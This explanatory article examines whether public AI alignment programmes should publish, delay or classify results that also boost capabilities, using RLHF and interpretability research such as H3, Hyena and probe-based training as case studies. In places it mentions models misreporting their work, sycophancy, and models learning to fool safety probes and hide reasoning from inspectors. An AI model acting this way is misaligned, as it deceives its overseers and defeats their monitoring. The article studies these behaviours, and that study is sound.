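# Publication, secrecy and capabilities spillover in public AI alignment programmes

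## The publication problem in public alignment research

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Several governments now pay for it through university grants and their own institutes. A public alignment programme is the alignment research that a government funds, runs or directs. Some of the results make AI systems more powerful as well as more reliable, so the government has to decide who may see them.

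Suppose a university team on a state grant wants to stop language models from misreporting their own work. Models sometimes claim to have finished a piece of software when they could not. The team trains a model to compare each report with the actual outcome and flag failures, and false reports become rare. The model also gets much further on jobs that take many hours, because it corrects its mistakes early instead of building on them. The government funded only the work on honesty, but the improvement on long jobs is very valuable to any company that sells AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It is also useful to a criminal who wants an agent to spend a night breaking into a hospital's network. Both improvements come from the same training method, so the team cannot publish how to make models more honest without also publishing how to make them better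 at long jobs.

### Capabilities and spillover

AI researchers distinguish alignment research from capabilities research, which an undated post, *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, defines as enhancing and expanding the abilities of AI systems. The post lists many projects that are both, such as teaching models to follow complicated instructions. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, distinguishes alignment research from mainstream AI research by the evidence each needs. Mainstream research has to demonstrate a system's abilities, while alignment research has to show that nobody can make the system do certain things.

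Capabilities spillover occurs when safety research also makes AI systems more powerful or more useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, discuss "capability externalities" and give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Spillover can occur without any gain in raw ability. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which alignment work makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society overall.

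It is hard to guess which safety results will spill over into capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's scores on ordinary tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge into one number for general ability, then measured how closely that number tracked the same models' results on tests that the field counts as safety tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the correlation across chat models was 81%. The ability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, so a high score for truthfulness mostly reflected general ability. More capable models were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Two standard measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy correlated with accuracy at 95.5% and 20%, although both are called calibration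 and sound equally relevant to safety.

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and the figures compare different models, not one model before and after a new technique, so they bear on tests more than on methods. The university team would still have to measure both honesty and performance on long tasks, with and without its training. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would use the correlation with capabilities measured by Ren and colleagues, and pay only for projects that stay under a ceiling. Such a rule might keep the worst cases out of a programme, but it does little for a team whose project looked like pure honesty research until the results came in.

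Plenty of alignment work can be published without difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares some safety advances to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share, which gives neither company much of a competitive advantage.

### Three reasons for secrecy

The danger in publishing is usually called an information hazard, a term from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone to cause it. Information can meet this definition and still do more good than harm, and Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response was to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. The paper lists many types of hazard, including three that are easily confused under the phrase "national security".

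Misuse by attackers is the narrowest of them. Bostrom calls it an enemy hazard, meaning that information makes an enemy stronger and so more of a threat. In the honesty case, the enemy is the criminal at the hospital's network, who could download an open model and train it by the published method. Alignment can also aid misuse more generally, since a model that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the size of this effect as an empirical question and proposes that technical papers on alignment routinely include a short assessment of it. Publication also helps defenders. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway. Publishing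 a software flaw often favours defenders, but nobody can assume the same of AI research.

A rival, by contrast, need not intend any harm. In what Bostrom calls a competitiveness hazard, a competitor learns something that weakens one's own position. Here the concern is a well-equipped laboratory in another country. This reason for secrecy is weaker when the knowledge makes the rival's systems safer. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Sharing the honesty in the new training method would similarly benefit both sides, but the team cannot share it without also sharing the stamina, which could help a rival compete.

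Faster progress by everyone is a separate worry. It falls under Bostrom's development hazards, in which new abilities can do damage whatever the state of competition. Someone who thinks AI already advances faster than anyone can make it safe will count a method that speeds up every laboratory equally as a loss, even if no criminal reads it and no country gains on another. Bostrom's discussion of military research shows how much this worry differs from a fear of rivals. A country with a long lead in weapons may be unable to keep more than about one generation of technology secret. If so, faster research does not widen its lead and pushes both sides towards more destructive weapons.

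Each reason for secrecy calls for a different remedy. Vetting readers can keep a method from criminals, but it does nothing to prevent a general acceleration of AI capabilities if the vetted readers work at the leading AI companies. If a country hosts those companies, briefing them while excluding foreign laboratories addresses the concern about rivals but probably makes the general acceleration worse.

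### From full publication to classification

Navaie proposes a ladder of four levels for alignment research: public release, release with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A government can also keep a result inside its own offices or classify it. Navaie puts delayed release last, but it fits more naturally next to public release, since a delayed paper eventually reaches everyone.

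Full publication makes the paper, code and trained model available to anyone, including AI companies, academic critics, rival states and criminals, and nobody can undo it. It also allows the most checking. Alignment research already gets little, and restricting publication would allow even less. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The figure is rough because one person coded only ten papers, and the 95% confidence interval runs up to 28%.

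Delaying publication gives people who already know of the result some time to build defences. Meanwhile, companies keep training models that misreport their work, and another team may publish first. Navaie proposes that researchers announce at once that they are holding something back, and why, so that others can contest the decision. The announcement carries a risk because, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

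Withholding details means reporting that the training made a model more honest and better at long tasks, while leaving out the recipe. Ministers, journalists and other researchers learn what is possible but cannot repeat the experiment. A good laboratory may not need the recipe, because the general idea, or the fact that something works, can be enough guidance. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. Navaie's proposal to separate evidence from recipe is modelled on the drug industry, which publishes trial protocols and data on adverse events but keeps its synthesis routes secret. The comparison makes the AI case look somewhat better than it is, because drug regulators see the manufacturing process even when the public does not.

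Under restricted access, the main findings are public, but only vetted people receive the data or the methods. Independent testing is still possible, and developers can adopt the technique if they are among the vetted, but discussion suffers. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gives an example in the Planned Obsolescence post *total research transparency would be nice*. METR was preparing a report on risks at AI companies, and the companies could redact what they had told it. For months only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the evidence, and when a wider range of experts joined in, they raised many new considerations. The employee argues for letting everyone see nearly all AI research as it happens, but concedes that this would wipe out the companies' trade secrets and much of the American lead over China.

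If a government shares the result only internally, it goes to ministries, state testing bodies and security agencies under an instruction that lacks the force of secrecy law. Officials can use it when they examine a company's model. The people who train the models never get it, so the misreporting continues in every commercial system. The university researchers also lose a publication that their careers may depend on.

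Classification is a government's formal restriction of information to people with security clearance, backed by penalties. It gives the fewest people access and places the tightest restrictions on them. Academics without clearance, including many foreign researchers, would have to stop doing this work. Oversight can also fail. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work), notes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's related argument that where access to secrets confers status, insiders have a personal reason to see publication as dangerous.

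### How a government differs from a company

Companies face the same choice and can decide based on their own interests. *On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety findings proprietary, and suggests motives such as a head start if the law becomes stricter, or a reputation as the only safe laboratory. Hoarding harms outsiders, because teams duplicate one another's work and competitors release models that the hidden technique would have made safer. A public programme has no market position to protect, but it faces pressures that companies do not.

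Taxpayers fund public alignment research and can reasonably ask to see the results. Funders can make publication a condition of their grants, and in some fields governments routinely release results. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), drew a comparison with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. In countries including Britain and the United States, freedom-of-information laws let people request records from public bodies, but not from private AI companies. Exemptions include national security.

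Security agencies in the programme's own state may want an AI agent that can work unaided for hours, and may want to keep other countries from having one. A state institute or a grant-funded professor is less able to refuse them than a company with its own lawyers and customers. Allied governments also expect to receive results, especially if they helped fund the work, and each government that receives a result makes a leak more likely.

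The most important difference is that a government usually has no AI model of its own. A company that discovers the honesty method can keep it secret and still use it to give its customers more honest answers. A government that keeps the method secret does very little for safety until some developer adopts it, and that developer gets the stamina along with the honesty. Giving the method to one company would give a private firm an advantage at public expense, while giving it to all of them would be close to publishing it. The developers who need the method for safety are also the ones whose faster progress worries people who fear general acceleration.

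### The present scale of public work

Public spending on alignment is still small. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round of its Alignment Project, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund's supporters include Canadian and Australian government bodies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so some of the firms best placed to exploit a spillover help pay for the research. In the United States, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026), has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in November 2026. AI for science gets far more money. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a programme that uses AI to speed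 up research but is not an alignment programme.

A national alignment megaproject remains a proposal. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) called for one that would include top-secret government data centres. In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but Lawfare describes its purpose as developing AGI. Scott's *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (4 December 2026) still argued for a response to AI risk on that scale.

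## RLHF and the growth of chatbots

People who argue about capabilities spillover cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) more than any other case. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about AI safety, developed it to train systems towards goals that nobody knew how to write as a formula. Five years later, OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. A public programme could easily have afforded the early work, since training a system to play one video game cost about $60 in computing and labour.

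### How RLHF works

A developer first trains a large language model to predict the next word on web pages, which gives it a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and a developer can stop there.

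RLHF then uses people's judgements. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

OpenAI then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the contractors' choices. It reads a prompt x and an answer y and produces a single number, r(x, y). For a pair in which the contractor preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, the training minimises

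loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

averaged over all the pairs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two scores into the predicted probability that a person would choose y_w.

Suppose the prompt is "Why does the Moon change shape?" Answer A is long, fluent and wrong, and answer B is short and right. The reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the contractor will prefer A. The contractor chooses B, so the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. If the contractor had chosen A, the loss would have been 0.31. Training pushes B's score up and A's score down. If B's score rises to 1.2 and A's falls to 0.8, the predicted chance that the contractor will prefer B rises to 60% and the loss falls to 0.51.

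In the last step the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read them. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model that trains hard against it will find answers that score well and read badly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting point, so that the training maximises

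r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made answer B eight times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.21, which reduces B's score to 0.99. A strange, flattering answer might score 1.5 with the reward model, but if it has become a thousand times as likely, the penalty of 0.69 reduces its score to 0.81, so training favours B.

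### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The method began with robots and games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips and asked which showed better behaviour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the system is given its true score. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the system learned most of the games to some degree but never passed the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a scoring formula, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did.

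Researchers had trained systems on human ratings since at least 2009, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues cut the amount of feedback needed by roughly a factor of a thousand. They estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage, and concluded that further savings on labour would bring little benefit.

Applying RLHF to language models took longer. Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, recounts this history in a defence of the work, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). OpenAI tried a prototype on an older type of language model in mid-2017, but the results did not look good enough to scale up. A larger team finished the first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and a second paper, on summarising text, brought the method close to commercial use.

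InstructGPT followed in 2022. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. The reinforcement learning used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These improvements in alignment also made the model more useful to paying customers.

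RLHF improved GPT-3's usefulness more than its raw ability. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF alone made the model worse on several standard tests of reading and translation, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. InstructGPT's obedience also made it more toxic than GPT-3 when the researchers told it to be toxic.

ChatGPT used the same methods with slightly different data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies. OpenAI (2022) said the underlying model came from a series that had finished training in early 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch, and could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster.

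### The dispute over net harm

Some people who care about AI safety concluded that alignment researchers had removed the main obstacle to bringing language models to a mass market. One critic, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. The critic thought these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and gave RLHF most of the credit because it seemed to be the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic also said that, among other laboratories working on capabilities, only Anthropic had built its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

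Christiano replies that researchers had to try the simple method before they could work on its failures. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had no interest in what would go wrong if someone did. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same techniques. RLHF also lets researchers produce and study realistic examples of AI systems that mislead their overseers.

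Christiano concedes that this defence has a weak point, because most of the follow-up work went poorly with models the size of GPT-3 and began to work only with later ones. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than those they needed. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else in the meantime and picked up RLHF when companies adopted it. He calls this the most compelling argument that the early work had little impact. It lowers estimates of both the benefit and the harm of having started in 2017.

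The other half of the defence is that RLHF would have come soon anyway, because any company that sells a language model wants it to follow instructions. Christiano also thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF. The InstructGPT results only partly support him. Raters preferred imitation-trained models to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt, but they preferred the full RLHF version to the imitation version about 73% of the time. More example answers might have narrowed that gap, since the imitation stage had fewer prompts to learn from than the reward model did.

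Later products provide some evidence, but most of it is confounded. In 2022 OpenAI offered customers text-davinci-002, which it had trained by imitation, and then text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF. Christiano considered the difference real but modest. The critic pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic judged it commercially unviable. Microsoft had supposedly trained Sydney without RLHF, but this was a guess. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done a poor job, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

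It is also unclear whether RLHF made ChatGPT popular. Christiano gave more weight to the free and simple chat interface, to training on conversation, and to the public not having noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. These explanations are hard to separate because the public never had the interface without RLHF, and developers had text-davinci-003, an RLHF model without the interface, for only days before ChatGPT's release.

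### How much time did it cost?

The main dispute is over how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of RLHF, and the two sides were closer on this than their tone suggests. The critic put total investment in AI for 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that as plausible. He estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because money that follows ChatGPT goes more directly into building general AI, and partly because of a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

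Those estimates are for the release of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was responsible for only part of its effect. The critic put that part at half or more, and half of eight to sixteen weeks is one to two months. Christiano guessed a few days for his own work on RLHF and early language models together. All these numbers come from an online argument and a few multiplications, and nobody has measured the effect. Still, they suggest that even a severe critic was thinking of months rather than years.

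A competitor that began work on RLHF in 2020, when GPT-3 made the problem of ignored instructions obvious, could have had a working method in 2022 if it had moved at OpenAI's pace. OpenAI needed about two years to get from its first prototype to its first finished project on language models, partly because the team had to build the infrastructure. But the critic's best point is that hardly anyone outside OpenAI's circle had started such work. If competitors had waited until imitation-trained chatbots disappointed their customers, the delay could have been a year or two longer.

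Time gained by withholding a technique is also worth less if progress catches up afterwards. Christiano argued that without RLHF people would underestimate AI systems for longer and invest less, then invest very fast once they noticed what the systems could do. Lower spending can also leave more room for fast growth later, so he thought it significantly better for the training run behind a society-changing AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. Another commenter objected that the extra time would help if people used it to decide against rushing ahead. This disagreement is more about politics than RLHF, and benchmark scores cannot settle it.

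### Measuring spillover

Ren and colleagues wanted to replace such arguments with measurement. They calculated a general ability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on twelve standard tests. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of results along which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation between them. The correlations compare the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test, so 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse.

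| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | AI judges like the model's conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users vote for the model's answers | 62.1% |
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | The model avoids stereotyped guesses | −37.3% |
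| Sycophancy | The model does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | The model lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests mostly measured general ability. The first two rows matter for RLHF because they test how much people, or AI judges standing in for them, like a model's answers. Ren and colleagues argue that a company can raise its "alignment" score by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as safety. They call this safetywashing, and they also apply the term to researchers who describe capabilities work as safety work to please a funder, which could be a public alignment programme. They recommend reporting every new safety test's correlation with general ability.

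RLHF also shows that a correlation across models reveals little about a single technique. Human raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a model more than a hundred times its size, though InstructGPT did not match the larger model's knowledge, and RLHF lowered some ability scores. If a reviewer had compared GPT-3 before and after RLHF on the study's twelve tests, the technique might have looked like pure alignment progress, even though it helped to create an industry. That kind of spillover comes from making models more useful, so a reviewer would have to look for it in customers' choices and companies' subsequent spending.

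The figures are also imprecise. If the 26 models were independent, a correlation of 62% would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 31% to 81%. Many of the models are closely related, so the true uncertainty is larger. The study points out that a low correlation does not make a test good. It also left out areas without established tests, including interpretability, whose spillover needs different evidence. Under the funding ceiling in the Pigouvian matchmaker proposal, a project that measured its success by human preference would probably have failed, while one that used the same training method but reported only how often a model makes things up might have passed.

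### RLHF after ChatGPT

Developers have since simplified and extended the method. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists three variants that don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on people's comparisons. Identity preference optimisation does the same without assuming that a hidden score explains people's choices, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation needs only single answers labelled good or bad.

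In 2025 and 2026, training on preferences has usually been one of several stages. For mathematics and programming, developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning with automatic checks, in which a program runs the model's code or compares its answer with a known solution. AI models also do much of the comparing that contractors used to do, often following written principles. Human preferences remain important for tone, helpfulness and refusals, where no program can determine which answer is right.

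### What a state programme could have known in 2017

If a government institute had produced the 2017 results instead of two companies, a reviewer deciding whether to publish them would have seen a simulated robot doing backflips and a system that played some Atari games about as well as existing methods. None of the results concerned language. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and ChatGPT, in the same month as the RLHF paper, and nobody had yet trained a large language model on it. A reviewer who tested for spillover would have found almost none, because on most tasks training with human feedback worked slightly worse than training with an ordinary score.

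A thoughtful reviewer could still have predicted that the method would be valuable to companies if AI systems ever became good enough at office work. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they wanted untrained people to be able to teach AI systems, at low cost, tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot specify or demonstrate it. Most office work fits that description. The reviewer could not have predicted when the method would become valuable or on what scale. Even Christiano, who was trying to apply it to language at the time, expected a result in the first half of 2018 and was wrong by more than a year.

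Withholding the paper would probably have achieved little. The formula for the reward model adapts a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Other researchers had published the basic approach for small problems by 2012, and the reinforcement learning algorithms were public. The institute would have had to hide the finding that the approach works on large problems with very little feedback, and a good laboratory could have discovered that with a few experiments. Announcing the result but withholding the code would have given away nearly everything of value. Restricting access to vetted readers would have done no better, since OpenAI and DeepMind would have been first on any list.

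Departing staff would also have carried the method out of the institute. Geoffrey Irving, who started the larger language-model team at OpenAI, later left for DeepMind, and others took their experience to Anthropic. A government can stop its staff from publishing, but short of classification it has few ways to stop them from using what they learned in a better-paid job elsewhere. Classifying a result about Atari games in 2017 would have looked absurd, and it would have kept university researchers from finding the method's faults.

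The evidence that could have justified caution came five years later. Ouyang and colleagues reported in March 2022 that, for their customers' tasks, it was more cost-effective to spend more on aligning existing models than to train larger ones. Any competitor could read that as commercial advice. Pre-publication reviewers could then have weighed a measured spillover against the safety benefits. But measuring it required GPT-3, a stream of customer requests and a company willing to pay for both. OpenAI met these conditions and was already selling the improved models, so a government that wanted to slow the spread of RLHF would have had to restrain the company's product as well as its paper.

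## Publishing interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Developers could use RLHF to train models at once, but an explanation takes more work to turn into a product. Many alignment researchers therefore regard interpretability as one of the safest subjects to publish on. Others think it has caused little spillover only because it has not yet explained much.

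### What interpretability finds

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers. Researchers search the activations for features, which are patterns that correspond to something a person would recognise, such as a place name or doubt about a fact. The simplest way to read a feature is with a small classifier called a probe. To build a probe for false statements, researchers run the model on thousands of statements they have labelled true or false, record the activations, and train the probe to predict the labels from them. Newer tools produce sentences, as when Anthropic trained its model Claude to translate its own activations into text.

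Other researchers look for mechanisms. Transformers have attention layers, which compare each word with the words before it. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of these layers that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy the word that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Professor Okafor" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" the next time it reads "Professor". The researchers argued that induction heads explain much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

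Engineers who know which mechanisms matter can try to design a more efficient architecture that does the same job. *Zoology* (2023) calls this mechanistic design. Engineers can also look inside a model to find out why its training went wrong, which wastes fewer training runs. Anthropic's interpretability team now does some of this for safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes work to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour and to anticipate how training will affect alignment. The same skills would help engineers find out why a model is bad at chemistry. Outsiders can hardly measure the gains from such debugging, because a company that fixes a training run has no reason to announce it. A third route is to use internal signals directly in training.

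### What Hyena and H3 owe to induction heads

People who worry about spillover from interpretability usually cite two architectures, H3 and Hyena, that researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published in 2022 and 2023. Both were designed to avoid comparing every word with every earlier one, as attention does, because doubling the length of a text then quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language than models that used attention.

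To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022) trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a special symbol appears somewhere in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model has to name the letter that followed the symbol's first appearance. In associative recall, the model reads a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2".

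| Two-layer model | Induction head task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that older state space models had trouble remembering what came after a particular word and comparing words that were far apart. They built H3 to do both. One component keeps a short memory of the latest words, and another can hold a word for the rest of the text. When the model reads "a 2", the short memory registers that "a" came just before, and a multiplication passes "2" into the long memory. When "a" appears again, a second multiplication retrieves the "2".

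Fu and colleagues chose these two simple tasks because work on induction heads gave them reason to believe the tasks mattered for real language. Interpretability therefore influenced the design of H3, but less than is usually suggested. Associative recall is much older than interpretability research on language models. *Zoology* traces it to psychological models of memory and to neural network research from 1969, and other groups were already testing new architectures on it in 2014. The form of the H3 layer came from linear attention, an existing substitute for attention that needs less compute.

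The gain on real text was modest. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower is better. On a collection of web pages, a transformer scored 20.6 and H3 scored 21.0, while the two older state space models scored 24.9 and 24.0. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the transformer. But Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction head task, scored 19.8 when it was also combined with two attention layers, so little of the H3 hybrid's advantage over the transformer came from the part of the design that interpretability had inspired. H3 hybrids also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer, but that speed comes from the running summary, which state space models already had.

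A few months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) also used recall and induction tasks from interpretability research, here to identify which properties of attention a replacement would need. The paper reports that the resulting design, Hyena, matched a transformer with 20% less training computation. Its detailed figures show a saving of about 18% for a model with 355 million parameters, at a slightly worse perplexity (9.2 against 9.1), and almost no saving for a smaller one. Hyena ran faster than ordinary attention only on texts longer than about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and faster than a well-optimised version of attention only on texts at least twice that long. All the language models in these tests had fewer than a billion parameters.

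Neither design replaced the transformer, but H3 influenced later models. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, credits H3 as the first state space model to close most of the gap with attention, and describes its code for fast computation as a direct ancestor of later methods. Tri Dao, one of H3's lead authors, later co-developed Mamba, which simplifies the H3 layer and makes what the model retains depend on its input. Several companies have since released models that mix Mamba layers with attention. Interpretability contributed to this line of work at an early stage, as the citations show. Without that contribution, Mamba would probably have appeared months later, but this is a guess based on the many groups already looking for a form of attention that needed less compute.

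### Training on a model's internal signals

In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to train the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, an open Google model, to make fewer false statements. The system uses four probes. One finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the chance that each claim is false. When that chance is high, the system prompts the model to keep, withdraw or correct the claim. The other two probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and these scores guide the training as a reward model's scores do in RLHF. The probes learned from examples labelled by a larger model with web search.

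The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Of that, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from repairing individual claims. The remaining 35 came from inserting the repairs into the answer while the model was still writing it, which led to fewer false claims in the rest of the text. The same monitoring and inserted repairs reduced false claims by about 30% in the original model, which had no extra training.

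Training hardly changed the model's general ability. Across ten standard tests, the largest change was a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on a broad test of knowledge. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not become vaguer. An AI judge preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, practically a tie. As with RLHF, a reviewer who compared ability scores from before and after training would have found no spillover.

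Prasad and colleagues estimate that using the larger model to check every repair during the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000. Using the probes cost about $3,800, roughly a ninetieth as much. A cheap reward for tasks that no program can check would be valuable well beyond honesty training. Prasad and colleagues next want to try the method to reduce flattery and to shorten a model's code and reasoning without loss of quality. Shortening code and reasoning would mainly make AI cheaper to run.

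In its announcement of *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire calls the result its first concrete demonstration of using interpretability to guide training. The result comes from one mid-sized model and one kind of error. The same grader labelled the training data and measured the improvement, though the researchers also checked samples by hand. So far the direct gain in capability is close to zero. The method could produce a large gain, but this is unproven.

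Publishing such a method can also harm safety without making any model more capable. If developers train a model to satisfy a probe, the model may learn to fool the probe instead of behaving better, which would make the probe useless as a warning. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The protection held in their experiment, but they warn that it could fail with further training. Losing such probes would matter more now than a few years ago. According to Lindsey, newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so inspectors who read only a model's text may miss problems.

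### The dispute over publication

Alignment researchers debated whether to publish interpretability research in 2023, soon after the H3 paper appeared. Supporters of publishing cited the usual benefits of outside scrutiny and career credit. One widely discussed proposal was to sort papers by risk. Researchers would first send work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish the rest. Fundamental insights into how networks operate would need the most care because they could lead to new architectures. Detection methods such as probes seemed less risky because they do not change how anyone builds a model.

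Three years later, Goodfire turned probes into a training method. A reviewer following the 2023 advice would have approved earlier papers on probes without much thought, and probably rightly, since those papers also gave developers a way to monitor their models. But the sorting is less stable than it looked, because a result's category can change when someone finds a new use for it.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, gave the best-known warning about publishing interpretability research. He supported the research and thought in 2023 that the field was probably not close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expected that if the field ever understood AI systems well enough to make a real difference to safety, it would find serious capability improvements first. He thought researchers would then have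 to work in private. He wanted a network of people across organisations who would share results freely among themselves and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought it much more important for people who work directly on capabilities to stop publishing than for interpretability researchers to do so.

His opponents argued that most advances in AI had come from larger models and from trial and error. When sceptics asked for a leading system that depended on interpretability, people usually named Hyena, which was not a leading system. Opponents also argued that, because far more people worked on capabilities than on interpretability, a paper that helped both fields equally would make a bigger relative difference to interpretability. Some expected interpretability to develop like other software tools, through thousands of small improvements by users rather than one great insight,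 and thought secrecy would prevent most of those improvements. One participant preferred a world in which capabilities were six months further ahead but everyone could look inside their models.

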